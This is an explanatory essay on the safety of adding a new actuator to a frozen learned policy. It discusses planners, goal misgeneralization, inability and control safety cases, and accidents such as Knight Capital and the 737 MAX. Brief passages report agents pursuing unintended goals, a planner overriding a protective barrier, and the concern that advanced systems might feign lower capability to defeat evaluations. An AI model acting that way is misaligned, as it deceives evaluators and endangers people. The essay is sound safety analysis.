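Suppose the robot stands at the closed barrier. The shelf is 10 metres away through the barrier and 30 metres away by a detour that starts to the east. During training, staff sometimes left the barrier open and sometimes closed it, so a frozen network has learned the value of both situations. With the usual reward of 1 for arriving and −0.01 per step, the robot's present position is worth 0.90 with the barrier open and 0.70 with it closed. The planner scores each action by adding the reward for one step to the value of the predicted next state:

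| Action | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| East | 29 metres left | −0.01 + 0.71 = 0.70 |
| North | Blocked by the barrier | −0.01 + 0.70 = 0.69 |
| South or west | 31 metres left | −0.01 + 0.69 = 0.68 |
| Lift, if the model predicts no effect | Barrier still closed | −0.01 + 0.70 = 0.69 |
| Lift, if the model predicts that the barrier opens | 10 metres left | −0.01 + 0.90 = 0.89 |

As long as the model predicts that lifting has no effect, the robot takes the detour. Once an engineer adds the rule that lifting opens the barrier, the robot lifts, although no learned weight has changed. It would also pass the test with the shelf on the near side by leaving the barrier closed, because opening it would save no steps. If staff had closed the barrier to protect someone working in the aisle, the planner would still open it unless the reward penalised that.

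The example is favourable because lifting leads directly to a situation that occurred in the value network's training. A raised fork might block the camera and make the value estimate wrong. Carrying a pallet is harder still, because the benefit comes only after the robot has lifted the pallet, driven with it and set it down. A planner that looks one step ahead would need an accurate value for the state with the pallet in the air, which never occurred in training. A planner that looks further ahead could continue until it reached a state similar to those in training.

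To plan with a new action, the search also needs a way to predict the action's result. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess and shogi, searches with the exact rules of the game, so programmers who add a move to the rules also give the search that move's result. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its model from experience. That experience would contain no examples of a new action, so the model's prediction for it would be as untrained as a new output in an ordinary policy.

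Building planning into a network doesn't remove this difficulty. Networks whose structure imitates a planning method generalise well across similar tasks, but Shen, Zhuo and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfer Value Iteration Networks* that these networks did poorly when the actions and features differed from those in training. The paper's remedy needs some training data from the new task.

### How a search can overlook a new move

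AlphaZero can't examine every sequence of moves, so a trained policy network tells it where to look. For each move, the network provides a *prior*, the probability that it would pick that move without any search. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes, the search uses the prior to decide which move to simulate next, and later in a game the program plays the move it has simulated most often. The usual rule is to simulate the move with the highest score:

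score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that began with this move, P is the move's prior, N is the number of simulations so far from this position, and n is the number of those that began with this move. The constant c sets the weight of the prior.

Suppose a new move wins at once, but the search hasn't tried it yet. Results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, an untried move counts as 0, and c is 1. The only other move has an average result of 0.2. If the new move has a prior of 0.1, the search first tries it after 17 simulations, finds the win and uses nearly all its remaining simulations on that move. If the prior is 0.001, the first try comes after about 42,000 simulations. With that prior, a program that runs 800 simulations per turn would never try the move, even though its rules describe the win correctly.

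The opposite error, giving a bad move too high a prior, does much less damage. Suppose the new move loses at once, but its untrained output gives it a prior of 99.3%, like the "lift" output that dominated in the robot with low logits. The search spends only about 22 of its 800 simulations on the move and then plays the other one. A frozen policy without search would choose the losing move almost every time.

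*Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that AlphaZero may underrepresent some actions when it can run few simulations. A newer version, Gumbel AlphaZero, starts its search by drawing a list of candidate moves at random, weighted by the network's logits, and then repeatedly drops the weaker ones, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026). The warehouse robot has only five actions, so the list could include all of them, and "lift" would then get a simulation however low its logit. In a game with hundreds of moves, a new move with a tiny prior would usually be left off the list. If the value estimates are accurate, the method is guaranteed to improve on the network's own policy, but it can do so without finding the new move.

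### Networks moved to games with different moves

Board games can test how frozen networks play with new moves and correct rules. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero-style networks on one game and used them in another without further training. Each transferred network played against one trained on the second game. Both used a search with the correct rules and 800 simulations per move.

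In Gomoku, players place stones and try to get five in a row. The network needs three sets of outputs, one each for placing a stone, passing and swapping sides. Dai Hasami Shogi is also about making a line of five, but players can move and capture pieces. Its network has 51 sets of outputs, 49 of them for different directions and distances of movement.

Soemers and colleagues filled the 49 sets by copying into each the weights for placing a stone. The network therefore rated all directions and distances alike at a given place on the board. They transferred nine networks, from five line-making games and four versions of a sixth, none of which involves moving pieces. All nine won 0% of their games at Dai Hasami Shogi.

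The copied weights gave the new moves similar priors, so a single tiny prior is an unlikely cause. The value estimates are a more likely cause, because the networks had learned to judge positions in which stones never move. If so, correctly predicting each move's immediate result was not enough, since the search still relied on frozen values for the positions that followed.

But new moves are only part of the explanation, because the networks also did badly when they were transferred between five line-making games that only involve placing stones. In 17 of the 20 transfers among these games, the network won less than 5% of the time. A player can also make many sensible moves and still lose every game to a trained opponent, so a score of 0% does not rule out some competence. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, a later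 summary of the work, that any result well above 0% may count as some degree of success.

After another 20 hours of training on Dai Hasami Shogi, the networks from the five line-making games won 50% to 54% of matches against the original opponent. The transferred design could evidently represent good play, but it needed training on the new game.

The most striking success was a transfer from Minishogi, played on a 5 × 5 board, to full shogi on a 9 × 9 board. Without further training, the Minishogi network won 97% of its games. Some moves were new because full shogi adds the knight and the lance, but the network already had outputs for movement in every direction. The network transferred from full shogi to Minishogi won 0% of its games.

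A weak opponent probably explains much of the 97%. Every network trained for 20 hours, but training runs more slowly on larger boards, so the shogi network got less practice in that time than networks for smaller boards. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game with one type of piece, also beat the shogi network in 53% of games. The result shows that a frozen network combined with search can cope with some new moves among many familiar ones, but it is weak evidence of how well they play.

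### Planning inside an ordinary network

The argument that an ordinary policy can't use a new actuator as a means assumed that the policy makes no predictions, but some networks do make them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate part for predicting what actions do. It has a memory and runs its layers three times before each move.

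The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicts whether the player will step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicts whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Together the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improve when the network gets extra time before its first move, and the network sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked.

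Bush and colleagues then altered the plan to test whether the behaviour would change too. In 200 specially designed levels, the player could take a short or a long path, and the network normally chose the short one. When they changed the network's internal activity to represent the long path, the player took it in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Similar changes to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of the same size worked in only 4% to 34%, so the network seems to act on these plans.

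*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how a similar network builds its plans. Parts of the network's memory, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. The weights between these channels encode how each action changes a position. The network uses these weights to extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Erasing the long-term information in the path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels.

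This internal planner is built around the actions from training. Suppose engineers added a "pull" command, which could free a box that is stuck in a corner and can't be pushed out. The network might be able to represent the box leaving the corner, since it already represents boxes moving in all four directions. But its weights encode what pushing does, and its final step turns a plan into one of the original moves. Training would not have connected the new output with freeing the box.

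Neither study added an action, so that prediction remains untested. Bush and colleagues found examples of planning in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes and some in which walls appeared or vanished. These changes altered the puzzle but not the effects of the four moves. A network trained with many different sets of moves might develop a more general internal planner.

### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

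Even if a planner or a more general network did use a new actuator as a means to a goal, that goal might differ from the one its engineers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of mismatch in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by changing an agent's surroundings. In the video game CoinRun, they trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin, as if its goal were to move right.

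Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it competently pursues a different goal. Their formal definition depends on whether the behaviour is more likely to come from an agent that maximises some reward or from an arbitrary policy. The same comparison could in principle distinguish a robot that uses its fork to pursue a goal from one that waves it about. The calculation is usually impractical, and they carried it out only in a simple grid world.

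Two more of their experiments show how such goals arise. In one, an agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests with keys, which were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. In the other experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials that counted.

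More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

None of these experiments added an action, but they bear on what a planner would do with one. If every delivery in training went to the north end of the warehouse, the frozen value network might rate positions by how far north they are. If the company then moved the shelf to the south, the planner could still head north and competently use its fork to open a barrier on the way. Switching from a policy to a planner could also change the goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that picks actions and the part that estimates values had learned different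 substitutes for the coin, so a planner that relied on those value estimates could pursue a goal that the policy's behaviour had never revealed.

Langosco and colleagues think an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that loses its skills, because a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad states. They argue that an agent that fails to do anything sensible poses only the risk of accidents.

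## Does inability to use an actuator make a policy safe?

A policy's inability to use an actuator prevents harms that require skill, but not accidents. Its value as a safeguard therefore depends on how many of the possible harms require skill. In a warehouse where people walk between heavy shelves, accidents may be the main risk.

### The argument in six premises

Researchers have worked out the inability argument most fully in writing about *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues apply the idea to advanced AI and compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying the diamond is safe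 because the robber is an infant, while a *control argument* is like saying it is safe because the robber is in jail.

Before the company fitted the fork, the robot couldn't lift pallets because it had nothing to lift them with, much as a robber in jail can't rob because he is locked up. Fitting the fork removes that physical barrier, so the company can then argue only that the policy doesn't know how to lift.

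Suppose the company worries that the robot will stack pallets in front of a fire exit. Adapted to this case, Clymer and colleagues' standard argument has six premises:

1. A *red team*, a group whose job is to find ways of causing harm, has listed the strategies that the robot or its users could follow to block the exit if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed safe *proxy tasks*, such as picking up an empty pallet and setting it down on a mark. A robot that fails at these can't carry out the strategies.
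3. The robot fails at the proxy tasks even after engineers fine-tune it on them, for example with recordings of a person operating the fork.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability that the robot has.
5. The robot will stay unable for as long as the company uses it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the robot are.

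The argument is stronger with a *margin of safety*, which engineers can measure by testing easier tasks. If the robot can't even line up its fork with a pallet, it is far from being able to block an exit, and a small improvement won't make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues think such tests alone could be enough to show that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the ways an attack could happen, then moves to proxy tasks and finally to test results.

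This is convincing for a harm like the blocked exit, because the robot would have to find a pallet, line up the fork, lift, carry the load to the right place and put it down, probably several times. But the third premise requires more than a robot that can't lift while its weights are frozen. The simulated humanoid that never got an apple into a bowl before fine-tuning succeeded 48% of the time afterwards. If a few hundred demonstrations would teach the warehouse robot to lift, it doesn't count as unable in Clymer and colleagues' sense. The company could reply that nobody will retrain the robot, but that is a control argument, because it depends on who has access to the weights.

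After fitting the fork, the company also has to recheck the fifth premise for every harm it had already ruled out. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers should keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

The evidence also doesn't support the conclusion that the robot can't cause the harm, because it covers only strategies that somebody might pursue, and the robot could cause the harm by accident. For example, a robot that rams an empty pallet and tips it over has failed the proxy task, so the test would count this as evidence of safety.

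### Harm without skill

The usual definitions of an accident don't require the system to have any skill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems. It also describes an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results", a definition that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes. A robot that raises its fork under a loaded shelf fits both definitions if the engineers didn't expect it to do that. But an engineer who connects a fork to an untrained output should expect it to jerk at first, so that movement would hardly count as unexpected.

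In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines an accident as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. This definition avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw the loss or on what the machine was able to do.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat incompetence as a major cause of harm. They argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that people debating ethical AI tend to overlook whether a system works at all. They use case studies to classify how such systems fail and the harm that results. On this view, a robot's inability to use its fork is a fault that needs fixing.

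Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so neither competence nor incompetence alone determines it. One of her examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep, and the captain had no indicator light to show the doors' position. The ship was travelling fast in shallow water, and its car deck had no walls to stop water from running to one side. It capsized, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed safely from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open.

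The same mistake was therefore harmless on one voyage and fatal on another. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The same is true of a robot's skill with a fork. A clumsy robot is safe in an empty hall with a high ceiling, but even a skilled one is dangerous if it lifts a pallet while someone is standing on it.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

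Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* how to search a design for hazards before anything goes wrong. They list four ways a command can be unsafe and state that no others exist. The table applies these four ways to the fork and to an emergency brake that the company might add later.

| Type of unsafe command | Fork | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The fork stays up as the robot drives through a low doorway | A person steps out and the robot never brakes |
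| Given when harmful | The fork rises under a loaded shelf | The robot stops dead with another robot close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot drives off before the pallet is clear of the floor | The robot brakes after hitting the person |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The fork keeps rising until the load hits the ceiling | The robot releases the brake while it is still rolling |

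A command of the wrong strength or direction counts as the second type. The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time.

An inability argument applies mainly to the second row, because misusing an actuator usually means doing something with it. The first row is a serious problem for the argument. Suppose the engineers add the brake as a fifth output filled with zeros, and the old logits are 5, 2, 1 and 0. If the robot samples its actions, it brakes on about 0.6% of steps. If somebody steps out five metres ahead, it has about a 3% chance of braking at least once in the next five steps. If it acts greedily, it never brakes, so it runs the person over even though it is unable to misuse the brake.

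An unused brake makes the robot more dangerous only if the company changes something else because it thinks the brake works. It might raise the speed limit, or let staff walk in aisles that used to be closed to them. An engineer who examines only the policy will miss this danger, since these changes don't alter the policy.

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 crashed in Warsaw in 1993 because its software delayed braking after landing (Thomas, 2018). Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the software kept them off until its sensors showed that the plane was on the ground. The conditions involved a weight of 6.3 tons on each main landing leg and a minimum wheel speed. The plane touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The reversers stayed off for nine seconds, until the plane was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre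 runway. The wheel brakes were also delayed. Two people died, although the software worked as its designers intended. The safeguard against using the reversers in the air (the second type of unsafe command) kept them off when they were needed on the ground (the first type).

The Mars Polar Lander is an example of a command given too early. Leveson and Thomas describe how its landing legs produced false signals when they unfolded. The software treated these as touchdown and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

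### How specific does the harm have to be?

How much protection incompetence can give depends on how many particular commands a harm requires. Suppose a robot picks each command at random from ten, all equally likely. A harm that needs six particular commands in one exact order has a chance of (1/10)^6, or one in a million, per attempt, while a harm that needs only one particular command has a one in ten chance at every step.

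| What the harm requires | Chance |
|---|---|
| One particular command at a given step | 10% |
| One particular command at least once in six steps | 47% |
| Six different commands in any order | 0.072% |
| The same six commands in one exact order | 0.0001% |

The more specific a harmful behaviour must be, therefore, the less likely a policy that can't use the actuator is to produce it. Specificity depends on the order of the commands as well as their number. The last two harms in the table both take six commands, but the first of these is 720 times as likely because its commands can come in any of 720 orders, while the second needs one particular order.

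The next factor is *exposure*, meaning how often the robot gets a chance to cause the harm. If it takes 10,000 steps a day, and nearly every step could begin the exact sequence, the sequence will occur about once in 100 days, or about once a day across a fleet of 100 robots. Each robot issues the single command 1,000 times a day. If that command is harmful only under a loaded shelf, and the robot spends 1% of its steps there, the command will cause about ten accidents a day per robot.

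Severity matters as well. If each of those ten accidents costs $1,000 and the exact sequence causes $1 million of damage, both kinds of failure cost an average of $10,000 a day, but a regulator might worry more about the rare one. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, where safety officials use a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. They mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a whole period of use as a possible limit. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sequence, the robot would reach that limit after about 1,000 attempts, on its first day.

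A severe harm doesn't necessarily take more commands than a mild one. Dropping a pallet on someone takes one command, and so does deleting a folder. The damage a single command can do depends mainly on the actuator, so a powerful actuator can make a completely unskilled policy dangerous.

The assumption that all commands are equally likely rarely holds for a trained policy. Suppose the harm is pushing a load into the ceiling, which takes six lifts in a row. If "lift" has a probability of 0.6% at each step, the chance is less than one in ten trillion. For the robot with lower logits, where "lift" has a probability of 99.3%, the chance is 96%, although neither robot has learned to use a fork. If each robot always chose its most probable command, the chances would be 0% and 100%.

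The policy's old skills can also supply most of a harmful sequence. Suppose the robot has to give five driving commands in the right order and then lift, and the drive is part of its usual route. If it gives each correct driving command with a probability of 93% and then lifts with a probability of 10%, it has a 7% chance of completing the sequence, compared with one in a million for random commands. Counting only the steps in the sequence would therefore make the robot seem much safer than it is.

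### Old code at Knight Capital

No well-documented accident involves a frozen policy with a new actuator, but there are close parallels among hand-written programs. Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when disused software started running again. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

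Knight had a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The program contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the on/off signal for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, customers' orders reached that server with the signal switched on. Power Peg started without its counter, so it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades.

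The program could do this without understanding markets, because it needed only a working connection to them and no signal to stop. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass that information on. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and now started there too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

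### More authority for MCAS

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the controller could move a much more dangerous actuator. The plane's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and this tended to push the nose up in certain conditions. So Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the *stabilizer*, the horizontal part of the tail. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

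During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports this finding from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official investigation of the first crash. The investigators concluded that the likelihood of pilots losing control was not adequately considered when MCAS was designed and certified. They also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a parts supplier.

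Every 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but Boeing designed MCAS to use only one at a time. In both crashes, the sensor in use was faulty and indicated that this angle was too high, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). MCAS then pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't counteract it.

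Boeing's tests didn't cover what happened. AirlineRatings, an airline safety website, reports from the Indonesian findings that Boeing had classed a false MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it didn't test the full 2.5 degrees of movement in a flight simulator or examine repeated false activations. Boeing also assumed, as official guidance allowed, that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the pilots in the first crash took longer.

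Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, does so only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer too far for the pilots to override. Boeing claims these changes will prevent the conditions in the first crash from recurring. But *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House committee's summary, also blames a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and poor oversight by the regulator. This supports Leveson's view that analyzing the controller alone isn't enough.

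### From written rules to learned policies

Both accidents show that a controller can do enormous damage without being skilled at causing it, and so can a learned policy. The 737 MAX also shows why an engineer should reconsider a controller whenever an actuator becomes more powerful. A wrong command that moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees is probably harder to correct than one that moves it 0.6 degrees. The same would apply if the company replaced a robot's fork motor with a stronger one.

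Knight's idle function, Power Peg, stopped working properly because Knight changed a part of the program that it depended on. Similarly, the logit of a masked output in a neural network can drift as the layers beneath it change. In both cases, nobody sees a problem until something reactivates the unused part.

The cause of a failure is harder to find in a network than it was in Knight's code. A test could have found Knight's missing counter in 2005, and anybody who read the code afterwards could see what had gone wrong. A network has no line of code that determines when to lift, so engineers have to infer this from its behaviour in the states they test.

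Hand-written controllers also tend to repeat the same mistake in the same direction, whereas random commands partly cancel out. If each command moves the fork one centimetre, 100 commands to go up raise it by a metre, but 100 commands that are each equally likely to be up or down typically leave it about ten centimetres from where it started. The two accidents are therefore a better guide to a greedy policy that always lifts, or one whose average motor output has drifted from zero, than to a policy that picks commands uniformly at random.

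They are also extreme cases and don't show how often new actuators cause accidents. Even so, neither would clearly count as a catastrophe by Clymer and colleagues' examples, which are billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. An inability argument that rules out only catastrophes could therefore be correct about a system that kills 346 people.

### Are accidents easier to contain than deliberate harm?

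A supporter of the inability argument could accept all this and still prefer an incompetent robot to a capable one with the wrong goal, because accidents tend to show up in testing. If a harm has a one-in-ten chance at each step, a test of 100 steps has a 99.997% chance of revealing it. If 3,000 steps pass without the harm, engineers can be about 95% confident that its rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the steps are independent and the test resembles normal use. A capable system with the wrong goal might behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Clymer and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might pretend to be less capable than they are.

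This is a good reason to regard accidents as the easier problem, but it applies best to frequent harms. A test of 3,000 steps would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million sequence. Tests also miss conditions that nobody thought to include, such as a wet runway with a crosswind.

People may also fail to act on warnings. Before the market opened on the day of its accident, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The second 737 MAX crashed more than four months after the first, when investigators already had reason to suspect MCAS. And the first sign of trouble with a fork may itself be an accident, such as a pallet falling on someone.

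Accidental harm is also easier to limit, because a robot that lifts at random won't look for a way around a fence, while a planner with a reason to get past might find one. If a steel pin stops the fork at knee height, the robot can't drop anything from higher up, whatever its outputs. But a limit only works if it can stop the action. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders, and the company ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

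### When inability ends

Even if a policy is safe because it can't use an actuator, that safety may not last. The networks that lost every game of Dai Hasami Shogi won about half their games after 20 more hours of training. If a company retrained its robot to use the fork for deliveries, it would also lose much of its evidence that the robot can't use the fork to block an exit. A language-model agent might be able to use a new actuator without retraining.

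The argument also gets weaker as systems become more useful. Clymer and colleagues rate it as weak for very powerful AI, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability but later ones will need other arguments, for which it found no well-established methods. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that control arguments will eventually fail as well, since they also depend on limits to what a system can do. It concludes that developers will then have to show that a system reliably won't cause harm even though it could.

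With enough retraining, the warehouse robot would rarely lift under a shelf by mistake or leave its emergency brake unused. But it would also have the skill to carry out harmful plans that it could not have managed before, so the company would need a reason other than lack of skill to believe that it won't carry them out.

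## How can a new actuator be connected without causing accidents?

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of Dota 2 in April 2019, gained several new actions after it was already a strong player. In this game, two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and updates keep changing what the heroes can do. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained one policy for ten months. During that time, its engineers made more than twenty changes to the game and the network, and carried the trained weights over each time.

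### Surgery on a trained network

The engineers called this process *surgery*. They wanted the enlarged network to play as well as the old one when training resumed. Setting all the new weights randomly would have sent noise through the rest of the network and made the policy play badly. Training would then have made large corrections that destroyed what the policy had learned.

When the engineers added units to a hidden layer, they gave each new unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. A unit with an activation of 0.7 and an outgoing weight of 0 adds 0.7 × 0 = 0 to the next layer, so the old behaviour stays the same. Training can later move the outgoing weight away from zero if the unit proves useful. The incoming weights have to be random because new units that started out identical would stay identical throughout training. The weights on new observations also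 started at zero.

Setting the new weights to zero doesn't preserve a policy's behaviour when the addition is an action, because softmax always gives the new action some probability. Berner and colleagues accepted an approximate match to the old policy's behaviour where an exact one was impossible.

After each operation, they set the learning rate to zero for several hours, so the policy kept playing but its weights didn't change. The training algorithm, Adam, scales each weight's update by running averages of its past gradients, and these averages needed time to adjust to the new network.

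OpenAI Five also played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself, whose weights were frozen. The engineers had to enlarge these versions too so that they would run with the new code. Berner and colleagues warn that if surgery damages a frozen version's play, the damage is permanent. The warehouse robot has the same problem, since no later training will correct badly chosen starting weights.

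### The buyback failure

When a hero dies in Dota 2, the player can wait for it to return or pay gold to revive it immediately (*buyback*). A hand-written rule controlled buyback for OpenAI Five until December 2018, when the engineers gave control to the policy.

In one attempt, Berner and colleagues switched control of buyback from the rule to the policy in all training games at once. The policy used buyback worse than the rule had. Because copies of the policy controlled the heroes on both sides, allies and enemies often misused buyback, and training adapted the policy's whole strategy to such games. Its overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues think it would probably have recovered, but perhaps only after repeating a large amount of training.

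"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes phasing in new actions wherever possible, starting with 0% of games and slowly rising to 100%. If the policy lost skill along the way, the team went back and tried again more slowly. When buyback is available in 5% of games, for example, the policy can learn from its mistakes in one game out of 20 while the other 19 still reward its old strategy.

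A frozen policy would avoid part of this failure. Training spread the damage, so without further training the policy's weights for fighting and collecting gold would stay the same. But the policy would also never stop misusing buyback.

Phasing in a new actuator does much less for a frozen policy, because the policy doesn't improve in the meantime. When its starting weights were zero, the warehouse robot had a 71% chance of lifting at least once on a 200-step trip. At 100 such trips a day with the fork connected, it lifts on about 71 of them. Connecting the fork on only five trips a day reduces that to three or four, which gives staff a chance to notice problems while there are few of them. Once the company connects the fork on all 100 trips, the robot again lifts on about 71.

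Frozen versions of OpenAI Five provide weak evidence of how a policy copes with a changed game. Berner and colleagues rated all the old versions in the final version of the game, including those trained before the policy controlled buyback. The ratings rise more steeply around the time the policy gained that control, and the researchers think this is partly because the test was unfair to earlier versions. But a major update to the game came six days later, so it is unclear from the ratings how much of the disadvantage came from the new action.

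Even with continued training, an extended policy may end up weaker than one trained from scratch. After the championship match, OpenAI trained a second policy from scratch on the final version of the game. The training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used in the first run, and the new policy won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It also benefited from settings engineers had worked out during the first run, so surgery may not explain the whole difference. A company that plans to add one fork and then leave the robot alone should at least consider training a new policy.

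A hand-written program could also control the warehouse robot's fork. OpenAI Five beat the world champions while hand-written rules still made some of its decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. The robot's policy could likewise keep control of the driving, and a short program could lift pallets at marked stations once the wheels have stopped.

### Learning which actions are valid

In the earlier experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, policies that had trained with the game's own mask collapsed when the test replaced it. The researchers' remedy is to teach the network to predict the mask:

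1. They add one small output per action to the network's shared layers. It gives a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the action is valid in the current state.
2. During training, the game's true mask still restricts the policy's choices. It also supplies the correct answers for the predictor, and the predictor's errors adjust the shared layers along with the policy's own training.
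3. When the true mask is unavailable, the program allows every action whose prediction is above 0.5 and blocks the rest.

Some mistakes matter more than others. If the policy would never choose an action anyway, a wrong prediction about it does no harm, but a wrong prediction about its favourite action can ruin its play. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore give each error a weight that depends on how much it would change the policy's choices. They compared this with *focal loss*, a standard method that concentrates on examples the predictor finds difficult, whether or not they affect the policy. These are the scores in Craftax, the survival game with 43 actions:

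| Network | Weighting of errors | True masks | Predicted masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | By effect on the policy | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| With a simple memory | By effect on the policy | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Largest | By effect on the policy | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Largest | Focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |

The largest network's score fell 11% when predicted masks replaced the true ones. The paper reports a 2% drop, but that figure compares the score with predicted masks, 43.2, with the 43.9 scored by a different policy that had trained without any mask. That comparison is the relevant one for someone who will have no mask when using the policy, and it means that training without a mask worked about as well in the end. The 11% drop better measures the effect of the wrong predictions.

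The 99% accuracy that Zabounidis and colleagues report for the predictors is less impressive than it sounds, because usually only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid. A predictor that labeled every action invalid would be right 81% to 88% of the time.

This method has to be part of training. For a policy that is already frozen, the engineers could train a separate predictor on recorded observations and use it to block the fork, but the experiments didn't test that. Someone would have to label the recordings to show where lifting is safe. The predictor also wouldn't make the policy better at lifting. Wherever it allowed "lift", the untrained logit would still determine how often the robot lifted.

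Mistakes would do more harm in a warehouse than in a game, so the engineers could require a prediction above 0.99 instead of 0.5. This would prevent more bad lifts but also block more good ones.

### Defaults and limits

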